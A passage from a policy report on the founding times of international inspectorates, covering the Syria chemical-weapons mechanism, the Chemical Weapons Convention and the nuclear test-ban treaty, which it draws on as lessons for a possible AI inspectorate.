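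The mechanism avoided the funding delays that had held up the Yugoslavia tribunal. According to *Letter dated 9 November 2015 from the Secretary-General* (Ban, 2015), the Secretary-General paid for the first three months under an existing authority for unforeseen expenses. The UN's regular budget took over in January. The investigators rented space from the OPCW in The Hague and began with evidence the fact-finding mission had already collected. They could therefore start without entering Syria, which did not sign an agreement on the mechanism's status until 11 December.

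The 98 days are a generous measure of the mechanism's speed. The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *First report of the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons-United Nations* (2016) dates the start of the evidence review to December 2015 and schedules detailed investigation of individual cases, including any field visits and witness interviews, for March 2016. If set-up is counted as lasting until March, it took about seven months of a one-year mandate. That is still quick for a body with no precedent for its task, and the main reason seems to be that another organisation had already gathered much of the evidence.

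### Proposals that never became bodies

The table includes only bodies that got past the veto. This selection effect makes the Council route look faster than it is for a typical proposal. Suppose sponsors propose ten inspectorates, and five start work after 100 days while permanent members block the rest. The average for those five is 100 days, but on that record a government proposing an eleventh would have only an even chance of getting an inspectorate at all.

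Two votes in the summer of 2015 show how much the Security Council's decisions depend on the subject. On 29 July, Russia vetoed a draft resolution to create a tribunal for those responsible for shooting down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine. Eleven members had voted in favour, two more than the minimum. Nine days later, the same fifteen members followed the same procedure and unanimously created the Syria mechanism. Russia opposed an international court for the airliner but was willing, at that point, to let investigators assign blame in Syria.

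Vetoes are on the public record, but some proposals never reach a vote because their sponsors expect them to fail. In 1999 a UN expert group recommended an international tribunal for leaders of the Khmer Rouge, the movement that had ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s. Cambodia's government and China opposed it, so the Security Council never voted on one. The UN and Cambodia instead signed an agreement for a joint court in 2003, and its first trial opened in 2009, ten years after the recommendation. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine and its allies wanted a tribunal for the crime of aggression. Russia would have vetoed it in the Security Council, so Ukraine signed an agreement for one with the Council of Europe, a separate regional organisation, in June 2025.

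There is no reliable count of ideas that governments drop before drafting, so the true success rate is unknown. The bias also extends beyond speed. Critics of the Yugoslavia tribunal complained that the Council had been selective, creating a court for one set of atrocities after doing nothing about others. In its first report, the tribunal did not deny this, but replied that new international institutions often arise "under the pressure of specific circumstances" and could serve as models later.

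Proposals also change so that the Council will adopt them. UNMOVIC had less independence than UNSCOM, and the Council gave the counter-terrorism directorate an expiry date. The Council created none of the six bodies to inspect a permanent member against its will. Its record provides little evidence of how quickly it could set up an AI inspectorate with access to American or Chinese facilities, because it has never done anything comparable.

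### Ending a body by refusing to renew it

A veto can also close an existing body, although it normally protects the status quo. If the body's mandate has an end date, it closes unless the Council votes to extend the mandate, and any permanent member can block the extension.

The Syria mechanism ended because the Council did not extend its mandate. The Council had renewed it for a year on 17 November 2016, but on 24 October 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a further extension. Two days later the mechanism submitted its final report, which held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun and the Islamic State group responsible for a mustard agent attack. Russia vetoed two more drafts in mid-November. A fact sheet by the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2018) records only that the Council "could not agree upon an extension" and that work ceased on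 17 November. The mechanism had been fully operational for almost exactly two years.

The panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea had lasted much longer. The Council created it in 2009 and renewed it every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the extension. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The panel's mandate ran out on 30 April, 33 days after the vote. The sanctions had no expiry date, so states still had to comply with them, but the panel no longer reported on violations. That October, eleven governments announced a replacement that operates outside the UN and lacks the Council's authority.

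A hesitant government may accept a temporary body more readily than a permanent one, which tempts sponsors to include an expiry date. But an AI inspectorate with a one-year mandate could spend most of its first year recruiting, and any permanent member could then block its renewal. Its inspectors would also know that a finding against a permanent member or its ally could prompt that member to veto the next renewal.

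UNSCOM's mandate had no end date, so when several permanent members grew uneasy about its confrontational methods in the late 1990s, they could not close it by withholding a renewal. Abolishing it required a new resolution, which the United States or Britain could have vetoed. The open-ended mandate kept UNSCOM legally in existence, but its inspectors had been out of Iraq for six months when its second chairman, Richard Butler, finished his term on 30 June 1999. Nobody replaced him, and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, ran what was left of UNSCOM until the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC that December.

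## Negotiating and ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, 1980–1997

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which drafted the Chemical Weapons Convention, decided by consensus, so any of its roughly 40 members could block a new inspectorate, compared with any of five governments in the Security Council. A little over 17 years passed between March 1980, when the conference set up a working group on chemical weapons, and June 1997, when the convention's inspectors started work.

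The table divides that time by what was delaying the next step. Most of the dates come from a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. The periods within the negotiation are approximate because several disputes overlapped.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 17 March 1980 to 6 August 1987 | 7 years 5 months | Soviet refusal of compulsory inspections on request |
| 6 August 1987 to 13 May 1991 | 3 years 9 months | Military and industrial secrets, and the right to retaliate |
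| 13 May 1991 to 3 September 1992 | 1 year 4 months | Final bargaining over the text |
| 3 September 1992 to 13 January 1993 | 4 months | UN endorsement and preparations for signing |
| 13 January 1993 to 31 October 1996 | 3 years 10 months | Collecting 65 ratifications |
| 31 October 1996 to 29 April 1997 | 6 months | Fixed waiting period of 180 days |
| 29 April to 1 June 1997 | 33 days | First conference, appointments and declarations |

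### Waiting for Moscow, 1980–1987

The working group had no joint American-Soviet draft to start from. Most of Geneva's earlier arms treaties had begun with one, according to *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century* (2000) by Ian Kenyon, a British negotiator who later ran the preparatory commission's secretariat. The two governments had held private talks on chemical weapons since 1976, but these ended in July 1980 without a draft, largely because of the Soviet intervention in Afghanistan.

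The private talks did settle several points that later went into the convention, including declarations of stocks, a ten-year period for destroying them and a technical secretariat. The two sides also agreed that one state could request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, but that the suspected state could refuse.

The conference's procedures slowed the work further. It met for only about six months a year, as Michael Moss explains in his doctoral thesis, *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2001). Twelve years of negotiation therefore included about six years of meetings. The conference also had to re-establish the chemical weapons group every year. The group received a wider mandate in 1984, but it could not do the final drafting until 1991.

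From the end of 1983 the negotiators worked on a single draft, the "rolling text", which they revised every year. Agreed passages appeared as plain text, rival versions of disputed passages appeared in square brackets, and footnotes and appendices recorded concerns that nobody had yet turned into treaty language. This kept delegates from reopening settled points, which Moss thinks had taken up much of the earlier debate. It did not resolve the disputes themselves, and in 1991 a fifth of the text, then about 220 pages long, was still in brackets or footnotes.

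The hardest dispute in these years was over challenge inspections. In April 1984, US Vice President George Bush presented a draft convention under which inspectors could enter government-owned sites at 48 hours' notice and the host could not refuse. The Soviet Union dismissed it immediately. The clause would have exposed far more of the Soviet economy than of the American one, because the state owned nearly all Soviet industry, while much of the American chemical industry was private. Moss suggests that the American drafters had in mind the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches of private property.

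Eastern governments also saw Western inspection proposals as a cover for spying. The Soviet Union had agreed in February 1984 to let inspectors watch the destruction of declared stocks, but they would have seen only sites it had chosen to reveal. In 1986 Britain proposed letting a state refuse a challenge inspection in exceptional circumstances, provided it offered another way to show that it was complying.

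The Soviet position changed on 6 August 1987, when the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the conference that his country accepted compulsory challenge inspections. The reasons lay mostly outside the Geneva negotiations. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and wanted better relations with the United States. Moss adds that the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 strengthened Gorbachev's position against officials who were used to secrecy. The negotiators had done useful drafting in the meantime, but the Soviet Union would probably have refused even a finished text in 1985.

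### Secrets and retaliation, 1987–1991

Western governments had demanded intrusive inspections for years, and now they had to consider what inspectors might see at their own sites. A US review raised the concern that challenge inspections could expose unrelated military secrets. The country had only just revealed its stealth aircraft, which it had developed in secret for years. In *Inspections on Request* (1990), Graham Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, still described the scope of these inspections as "a particular difficulty".

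Governments found a technical solution to this problem by running trial inspections. Britain ran six at highly sensitive sites and in 1990 presented the resulting method, "managed access". Under managed access, the host can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict sample analysis to checking whether certain chemicals are present. The host can also limit inspectors to a share of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones. Other governments ran trials too. A 1990 Soviet paper to the Conference on Disarmament describes one at a military facility, and Spain reported on another in June 1992.

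In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a version of challenge inspection with extra safeguards for the host country, which became the basis of the final text. The host may propose a different boundary for the site, and if 24 hours of negotiation don't produce agreement, the host decides. Inspectors should reach that boundary within 36 hours of arriving in the country, then negotiate what they can see inside it.

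The negotiators also made these inspections hard to block. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop one only if three quarters of its members, or 31 states, vote to do so within 12 hours. No single government can therefore veto an inspection, and abstaining has the same effect as voting to let it go ahead.

Inspecting private companies was a separate problem, because most states needed new laws to give inspectors access. The United States tested an inspection procedure at a private chemical plant from 21 to 23 February 1989, and other countries ran similar trials. That September, Australia brought 66 governments and the chemical industry together in Canberra. The eventual rules let most plants report their output in broad ranges, and the convention limits how often inspectors can visit lower-risk plants.

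The companies were more willing to cooperate than many governments had expected. According to Kenyon, industry leaders had decided early on that they needed to be seen to support a ban. In 1991, industry representatives from North America, Europe, Japan and Australia offered to open any commercial chemical site to inspectors. Moss lists the governments' slowness to involve the industry as one reason the talks took so long.

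The dispute over retaliation was political. France wanted to let states keep a "security stock" of chemical weapons while others still had them, and at one point suggested 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes. The United States, which had begun producing a new type of chemical munition in 1987, also supported keeping a reserve.

American-Soviet talks narrowed this gap without closing it. In September 1989 the two governments agreed to exchange data on their chemical weapons and to visit each other's facilities. In June 1990 they agreed to stop production and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002. After further cuts, each would keep 500 tonnes until a later conference decided whether to eliminate the rest.

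The Gulf War changed American policy. Coalition troops had faced an Iraqi army that possessed chemical weapons but did not use them. Moss thinks this confirmed a view some already held, that chemical weapons had no value as a deterrent, since the coalition had other ways of threatening Iraq. On 13 May 1991, 40 days after the Security Council ordered Iraq to disarm, Bush, by then president, announced that once the convention was in force, the United States would give up chemical weapons even for retaliation and destroy its whole stock within ten years. Kenyon credits this decision with settling the issue.

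### Finishing the text, 1991–1992

Bush also proposed a target date for the convention and asked the conference to stay in continuous session if necessary. The conference agreed, set 1992 as its goal and at last allowed the negotiators to do the final drafting. Moss estimates that at its normal pace the conference could not have finished before 1996, "if then". This rough estimate suggests that the change in schedule alone may have saved several years.

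In March 1992 Australia submitted a complete draft with compromise wording for the unresolved disputes. The German chairman of the talks, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, released his own complete text on 22 June. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992), which he issued four days later, presented the main elements as a single compromise package covering challenge inspections, industry, old weapons, the Executive Council and other subjects.

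Von Wagner then got the delegations to accept that his draft could be changed only by unanimous agreement. Under the usual consensus rule, one objection could keep a passage out of the agreed text, but now one objection could block any change to his wording. Moss suspects that some delegates did not realise what they were agreeing to. The draft could still change with enough support, and von Wagner offered a package of amendments on 7 August.

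Some of the last disputes concerned abandoned weapons and export controls more than verification. China would agree only if the convention obliged states to destroy chemical weapons they had abandoned abroad, because Japan had left large quantities in China in 1945. Many developing countries objected to the export controls of the Australia Group, a set of mostly industrialised states that restricted trade in certain chemicals. Australia promised on the group's behalf to review those controls for countries that complied with the convention.

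Allocating seats on the Executive Council was among the most difficult issues. Western states joined the consensus only after agreeing which of them would hold each of their seats for the first 16 years. The conference interrupted its final day so that the Asian states could make a last attempt to agree on theirs, but they failed and settled their first list only in 1997. The text went to the UN on 3 September 1992, 73 days after von Wagner released his draft.

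For at least seven of the negotiation's twelve and a half years, the diplomats in Geneva were mainly waiting for a change in Soviet policy, which they could do little to bring about. Technical problems determined the pace for at most about four years, from 1987 to 1991, and for most of that time the dispute over retaliation would have prevented agreement anyway. The trial inspections were short, with the American one lasting three days. Governments could have run them years earlier, since a practice inspection on a country's own territory does not require a treaty.

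### Collecting 65 ratifications

The convention could enter into force only after 180 days had passed since the 65th ratification and two years had passed since it opened for signature. The two-year requirement guaranteed the preparatory commission a minimum of time.

The convention opened for signature on 13 January 1993 and could not enter into force until at least two years later, on 13 January 1995. To meet that date, 65 states had to ratify by 17 July 1994, about 18 months after the opening. This roughly matched the official timetable at the time, which Moss reports as 12 to 18 months and calls "grossly over optimistic". Moss applies the timetable to entry into force, but the two-year minimum ruled that out, so it presumably referred to the ratifications.

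Hungary deposited the 65th ratification on 31 October 1996, and the convention entered into force 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. That was 1,567 days, or four years and three and a half months, after it opened for signature. Even counting from the agreed text of September 1992, the wait was four years and eight months, so the five years sometimes cited is too high. The convention could not have entered into force until two years after it opened for signature, so slow ratification added two years and three and a half months.

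It took nearly four years for 65 states to ratify the convention, although 130 had signed it in Paris. Ratification was slow partly because the convention required a lot of domestic work. Each government had to make the banned activities a crime and set up a national authority, and most also needed laws to collect data from companies and let inspectors in.

Ratifications sped up once states had a fixed date to meet. SIPRI counted 74 ratifications on 15 April 1997, only nine more than when Hungary ratified five and a half months earlier. Kenyon gives a total of 87 by entry into force, so another 13 states ratified in the last two weeks.

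### The US Senate and the deadline

The United States was one of those 13. It had signed on the first day, and President Bill Clinton's administration submitted the convention to the Senate in November 1993. Ratification needed two thirds of the senators voting. Jesse Helms, who opposed the convention, chaired the committee responsible for it from 1995. In September 1996 the administration called off a vote it expected to lose.

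Hungary ratified seven weeks later, which meant the convention would enter into force with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, its citizens could not work for the OPCW and it could not take part in the organization's decisions. It was also due to pay a quarter of the budget. On 24 April 1997 the Senate consented to ratification by 74 votes to 26, about three years and five months after receiving the convention. The government deposited the ratification the next day, four days before the convention entered into force.

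The Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent. The convention does not permit reservations, but according to Moss the conditions went unchallenged.

The deadline was probably not the only reason for the change. The presidential election of November 1996 fell between the cancelled vote and the successful one, and Clinton's opponents may have found it easier to support the convention once the campaign was over. The deadline put pressure on the Senate only because the convention could take effect without American ratification. The nuclear test-ban treaty cannot take effect until every listed state ratifies it, so a reluctant legislature in one of those states faces no such deadline.

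### Building the OPCW before it existed

The preparatory commission first met in The Hague on 8 February 1993, less than four weeks after the convention opened for signature. An earlier proposal would have started it only after the 35th ratification, which came about two years later. Moss thinks the commission would then probably not have finished its work before the convention entered into force.

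All signatories could take part. They met for about a week every three months, and expert groups worked on particular subjects between meetings. One of the two main working groups handled administration, such as budgets and staff rules, and the other handled verification, including inspection procedures, equipment and training. A $500,000 loan from the UN, repayable within 90 days, covered the initial costs. The first budget was $8.84 million.

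The commission spent three years negotiating with the Dutch authorities over a headquarters. The developer wanted a tenant for 15 years, but the OPCW did not exist yet, and its diplomatic immunity would have made a lease unenforceable in Dutch courts. A trust set up by the Dutch government signed the lease in its place. The agreement was not reached until March 1996, so the OPCW had to open in temporary offices on two sites a kilometre apart.

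The commission also had to work out how inspectors would travel at short notice. Keeping an aircraft ready would have meant paying for standby crews and a second aircraft in case the first broke down. The commission instead designed a standard equipment package that airlines would carry, and member states were asked to give inspectors visas valid for at least two years.

Until October 1996, nobody knew when the convention would enter into force, which made it hard to decide when to hire and train people. The 180-day waiting period made these decisions easier. The first training course, planned to last six months, began in January 1997. When the convention entered into force, 148 trainees were in the final stages of the course, and the secretariat had filled 175 of its 229 posts.

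The OPCW then lost part of this workforce because some countries ratified late. The commission could employ people from any signatory state, but the OPCW could employ only citizens of member states. It could initially recruit just 115 of the inspectors in training. Russia, Iran and Pakistan had not ratified in time, so six senior staff members from those countries, including the head of a division, had to step down. All three joined before the end of the year.

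The commission had also planned for too few inspectors. It had assumed that the United States and Russia would inspect each other's stocks under their 1990 agreement, with the OPCW only checking the results, but that agreement never took effect.

Walker notes that the commission was also supposed to complete tasks left over from the negotiations, but it was less successful at this. Its final report contained 63 paragraphs of unresolved issues because the experts often could not reach consensus. They had not even agreed on how dilute a chemical had to be before a state could leave it out of its declaration. The OPCW nevertheless started receiving declarations and carrying out inspections.

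The first conference appointed José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, as director-general on 13 May 1997, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The founding members had 30 days from entry into force to declare their chemical weapons. The United States sent its declaration on 29 May, the last day allowed, the Arms Control Association reported. On 1 June, inspectors began a visit to the American destruction plant at Tooele in Utah.

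Inspecting the American chemical industry took much longer, because Congress was slow to pass the law needed to collect data from companies. Firms in other countries complained that inspectors were visiting them, some of them repeatedly, before any American competitor. Writing in 2000, Kenyon expected the first inspection of an American chemical company that May, three years after the convention entered into force.

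## Entry-into-force rules and interim bodies: the nuclear test-ban treaty

The Conference on Disarmament, which spent twelve years on the chemical convention, negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) in under three. Talks ran from January 1994 to 9 August 1996, according to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a short history from an international doctors' campaign against nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September, and 71 states signed it when it opened for signature on 24 September. Under its first article, members promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (quoted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026).

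Thirty years later the treaty is still not in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its Annex 2 have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Its founding time, counted from January 1994, is almost 33 years so far.

### Why the treaty names 44 states

The negotiators left the entry-into-force clause until very late. In the first 30 months they did little more than list the options, according to *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR). They expected to settle the clause at the end, as had happened with earlier treaties, including the chemical convention.

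The dispute was about India, Israel and Pakistan. All three could build nuclear weapons, and none had joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which recognises the Security Council's permanent members as nuclear-weapon states and bars all other parties from acquiring such weapons. Most countries had already accepted that bar, so a test ban would add little to their obligations. Britain, Russia and China wanted the ban to take effect only once India, Israel and Pakistan had joined it. Weston, the British ambassador, argued that requiring only a certain number of ratifications offered "no guarantee of adherence" by the countries that mattered.

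Naming India, Israel and Pakistan in the treaty might have looked like recognising them as nuclear powers, so governments sought a neutral criterion that would include them. Russia suggested states with nuclear reactors or research programmes, and Britain suggested membership of the Geneva conference. In March 1996 the British delegation instead suggested a formula that covered only the five recognised nuclear powers and these three states. India and Israel complained that it singled them out, while Japan and South Africa feared that it would make the three look legitimate.

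In late May the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, needed a complete draft. He used a British-backed list for the entry-into-force clause, naming the 37 states due to host a main seismic station or a radiation laboratory for the treaty's monitoring network. He later said he had meant it as a placeholder to provoke the delegations into finding something better. But Russia declared the clause final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it. On 26 June India withdrew its stations from the network in protest.

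That evening the delegations met to discuss the clause. After an angry exchange between the British and Indian ambassadors, the Mexican moderator asked each delegation whether it could accept the draft. UNIDIR's account suggests that most understood the question as whether they had instructions to oppose it. Only India said it could not accept the draft, although several others said they would have liked something more flexible.

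Ramaker then replaced the list of 37 with the present one, which contains the 44 states that were taking part in the conference on 18 June 1996 and appeared in the IAEA's lists of countries with research or power reactors. The negotiators left out Iraq because the United States did not want Saddam Hussein to gain leverage by threatening not to ratify. They kept North Korea on the list even though they understood this risk.

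The treaty may not have needed so strict a rule. The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties* describes China as adamant about the three outsiders and Russia as unwilling to join without China. UNIDIR is less sure about Russia. A former US official recalled a memo in which Russia proposed that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the conference had not finished by September. If the recollection is right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that did not depend on India. Britain also softened its position at the end of June, apparently after President Clinton raised it with Prime Minister John Major at a summit in Lyon, but by then it was too late to reopen the clause.

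### India, the US Senate and Russia

India had warned the other negotiating states of its objections for months. In January 1996 it proposed that the treaty enter into force only after all its members had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. Without such a commitment, it argued, a test ban would freeze the existing nuclear powers' advantage. It also objected to the list of states that had to ratify the treaty, which it saw as an attempt to coerce a sovereign state. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in July that countries which insisted on listing India "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

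India's opposition prevented consensus at the conference, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly. India could not block adoption there, but it could still block entry into force because Annex 2 lists it among the states that must ratify first. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), written eight months after the treaty opened for signature, already called India's refusal "the main stumbling block".

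The British thought a strict entry-into-force rule would reassure Pakistan that it would never be bound without India, so Pakistan would sign, and India would then dislike being alone outside the treaty. George Perkovich, an American specialist on South Asia's nuclear politics, warned negotiators in June that making the treaty depend on India was "self defeating" if India was unlikely to join. Pakistan voted for the text but said it would not sign until its regional situation allowed, which diplomats understood to mean after India signed. Neither country has signed the treaty.

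The other listed states ratified fairly quickly at first. By my count from the dates in CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 26 of the 44 had ratified when the US Senate voted on 13 October 1999.

Fifty-one senators voted against the treaty and 48 voted for it, but approval needed a two-thirds majority, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Opponents argued that the ban would make it harder to modernise American weapons and that other countries could cheat undetected (Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification, but no president has brought the treaty back to a vote.

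Senators faced no deadline like the one that had helped win their approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Even if the United States had ratified the test-ban treaty, 17 other listed states would still have had to ratify it.

Ten more listed states ratified after the vote, the last of them Indonesia in February 2012, which brought the total to 36. The total fell when Russia, which had ratified in 2000, withdrew its ratification in November 2023 to "mirror" the American position, as the Arms Control Association puts it. The withdrawal shows a further weakness of a long list, which is that states that ratified early can change their minds while the last ones delay.

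On 24 September 2026 the treaty had 188 signatures and 179 ratifications, 35 of them from the 44 listed states. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but have no ratification in place, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Tonga was the latest country to join, signing and ratifying on 7 July 2026, according to Overheid.nl's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the Dutch government's record of the treaty. It was the 23rd state to ratify since Indonesia, but none of the 23 is on the list, so their ratifications have not brought the treaty closer to entry into force.

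The treaty provides for conferences on speeding up ratification, but they cannot waive the entry-into-force rule. The fourteenth conference, held in September 2025, regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the missing states in its final declaration, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The politics have since become harder. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume testing.

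### A named list against a simple number

Governments proposed several other rules during the talks. The ratification dates show when the treaty would have met each of them.

| Rule | Origin | Condition met |
|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | 19 March 1999 |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | 12 July 2000 |
| Any 65 states | Chemical convention | 20 September 2000 |
| Any 75 states after five years, unless a ratifier asks for a conference | Ramaker, June 1996 | 24 September 2001 |
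| 40 states, including the five nuclear powers | Sweden | Not met |
| 95% of listed states (42 of the final 44) | United States | Not met |
| All 44 listed states | Adopted text | Not met |

With the chemical convention's rule and the same 180-day wait, the treaty would have entered into force on 19 March 2001, about four and a half years after it opened for signature. It would have been in force by 2002 under every rule in the table that names no states, but would still not be in force under any rule that names some. These dates are only a rough guide, because governments might have ratified at different times under a different rule. Some may have ratified early because they knew that doing so would not bring the treaty into force, while others might have hurried to get a seat at the first conference.

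Weston's argument still has some force. In March 2001 the treaty would have bound Britain, France and Russia but not the United States, China, India, Israel or Pakistan. Inspectors would have had no right to enter any of those five countries.

UNIDIR replies that treaties gain members after they take effect. The NPT required ratification by three named states and any 40 others, and it entered into force in 1970 without China or France, which both joined in 1992. If it had required ratification by every state with nuclear capabilities, it would probably never have entered into force. The test-ban treaty's record since 1996 supports UNIDIR's view. Its strict rule was supposed to bring in the three outsiders, but after thirty years none of them has ratified. A treaty in force might not have persuaded them either, but it would have had an inspectorate for everyone else.

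Simple arithmetic shows how fragile a long list is. Suppose that each of the 44 states is 95% likely to ratify and that each decides independently. The chance that all of them ratify is 0.95 multiplied by itself 44 times:

0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10, or about 10%

If each of the 44 states had a 99% chance of ratifying, the chance that all of them would ratify is 0.99⁴⁴, or about 64%. For even odds, each state would need about a 98.4% chance. Allowing two hold-outs, as the American 95% rule would have done with this list, raises the earlier figure of 10% to 62%. Entry into force is much more likely if the treaty requires only a set number of ratifications from any states. If 185 states could join and each had only a 50% chance of ratifying, the chance of reaching 65 would be above 99.9%.

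In reality, states' decisions depend on one another. Pakistan is waiting for India, and Russia withdrew its ratification because of the United States. At the 2025 conference, Egypt tied the treaty to universal membership of the NPT, which Israel has not joined, while Israel tied its own ratification to the situation in the region (Bjertén (2025), in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Languishes Amidst Geopolitical Standoffs*). Such links can raise or lower the chance that the treaty enters into force. If all 44 states moved as one bloc, the chance would be 95% instead of 10%, but it would be zero if any two of them each refused to ratify before the other.

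Giving every state the same odds is also unrealistic, because the list's supporters chose it to include the states least likely to join. The chance that all 44 ratify cannot be higher than the chance that the most reluctant state does, regardless of how the states influence one another. If India is 10% likely to ratify, the treaty has at most a 10% chance of entering into force, even if the other 43 are certain to ratify.

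### Thirty years of an interim body

The signatories set up a preparatory commission on 19 November 1996, 56 days after the treaty opened for signature. Its secretariat started work in Vienna on 17 March 1997, 174 days after the opening. The commission is usually called the CTBTO, after the organisation it is preparing, which will not legally exist until the treaty is in force.

The commission's main job is to build the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network to detect nuclear explosions. Seismic stations pick up shocks in the ground, hydroacoustic stations sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations very low-frequency sound in the air. Other stations collect radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025 the commission had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories for analysing particles. It had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts and an annual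 budget of about $139 million.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests and can detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, according to its head, Robert Floyd (CTBTO, 2026). At the 2025 conference, Floyd counted around 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty and fewer than a dozen since. The treaty does not explain all of that decline. The United States, for example, had stopped testing in 1992, before the negotiations began.

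A quicker entry-into-force rule would not by itself have produced a working monitoring system. The commission did not have to wait for the missing ratifications to build the network, but the work was still slow, averaging about ten certified stations a year. At that rate, only about 40 would have been ready by March 2001, when the chemical convention's rule would have brought the treaty into force. A firm date might, however, have led governments to pay for faster construction.

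Some of the commission's equipment is wearing out before the treaty has taken effect. The commission has extended the life of its major equipment, but warns in its annual report that it cannot keep running ageing machines indefinitely. Its funding has also become less secure. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84% of that year's dollar contributions, compared with 95% a year earlier, and 104 states had paid in full. Colombia and Guatemala declared when they ratified the treaty that they would owe nothing until it entered into force.

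The commission also depends on the goodwill of the countries that host its stations. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed agreements or arrangements covering the facilities on their territory, and 42 of those are in force. A host can withdraw its stations, as India did in 1996.

### What the commission cannot do

The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections unless the treaty enters into force. Members could then ask for inspectors to visit the site of a suspicious event at short notice. For now, the commission can only prepare, and the 33 staff in its inspection division write procedures, test equipment and train. Namibia agreed to host a full field exercise in 2026, the first since Jordan's in 2014.

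In February 2026, the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* reports that an American official gave the exact time and a magnitude of about 2.75. Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at that time (CTBTO, 2026). They were far below the 500-tonne threshold, so the data could not establish their cause. Floyd added that the treaty contains mechanisms for settling such claims, but that nobody can use them until it enters into force.

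In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), its director, Daryl Kimball, proposes that the nuclear powers agree, as a stopgap, to voluntary checks at their former test sites. Campaigners suggested much the same in 2005, and some governments called it premature. Voluntary checks would not require ratification, but the governments under suspicion would have to consent to them.

An interim AI inspectorate could probably do less than the test-ban commission. A nuclear explosion sends shock waves across borders, so the commission can learn a great deal without entering the country responsible. Satellite images can show a large data centre and its power supply, but not what its chips are computing. Checking that would require access to the site or its equipment, and the test-ban commission has never had that kind of power.

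### Provisional application

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, allows a treaty to be applied provisionally if its text provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was applied provisionally from 1948 and governed much of world trade until the World Trade Organization took over in the 1990s.

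Austria proposed provisional application of the test-ban treaty in June 1995 and again in February 1996. Under the proposal, if the treaty was not in force two years after the first ratification, the states that had ratified it could hold a conference and decide to apply some or all of it among themselves. They would also decide how to fund this and verify compliance.

The United States objected most strongly, arguing that provisional application lacked full legal force, so inspectors could not investigate a suspected violation without the suspected state's cooperation. Other delegations asked whether a decision to apply the treaty provisionally would bind a state that had ratified the treaty but voted against the decision. The final text contains no clause on provisional application. The commission instead runs its network under the resolution by which the signatories created it and its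 arrangements with host countries.

The American objection was only partly right. The UN's International Law Commission concluded in 2021 that provisional application creates binding obligations between the states taking part. Like a treaty in force, it does not bind states that stay out.

Fiji ratified first, on 10 October 1996, so Austria's conference could have met from October 1998. By then 21 states had ratified, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. They could have allowed inspections of one another, but not of the United States, Russia, China or India. Provisional application would have given the treaty an inspectorate early, though mostly for countries that few people suspected of testing.

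A government can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally just by notifying the others that it does not intend to join. Domestic law can be another obstacle, because some constitutions require parliament to approve important obligations before a government takes them on. Governments could apply an AI treaty provisionally without waiting for other countries to ratify it, but each government that mattered would still have to choose to take part.

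### How fast states ratify weapons treaties

| Treaty | Opened for signature | States required | Entry into force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | August 1963 | 3 named | October 1963 | 2 months |
| NPT | July 1968 | 3 named and any 40 others | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Biological weapons | April 1972 | 3 named and any 19 others | March 1975 | 2 years 11 months |
| Chemical weapons | January 1993 | Any 65 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
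| Comprehensive test ban | September 1996 | 44 named | Not in force | Over 30 years |
| Nuclear weapons ban | September 2017 | Any 50 | January 2021 | 3 years 4 months |

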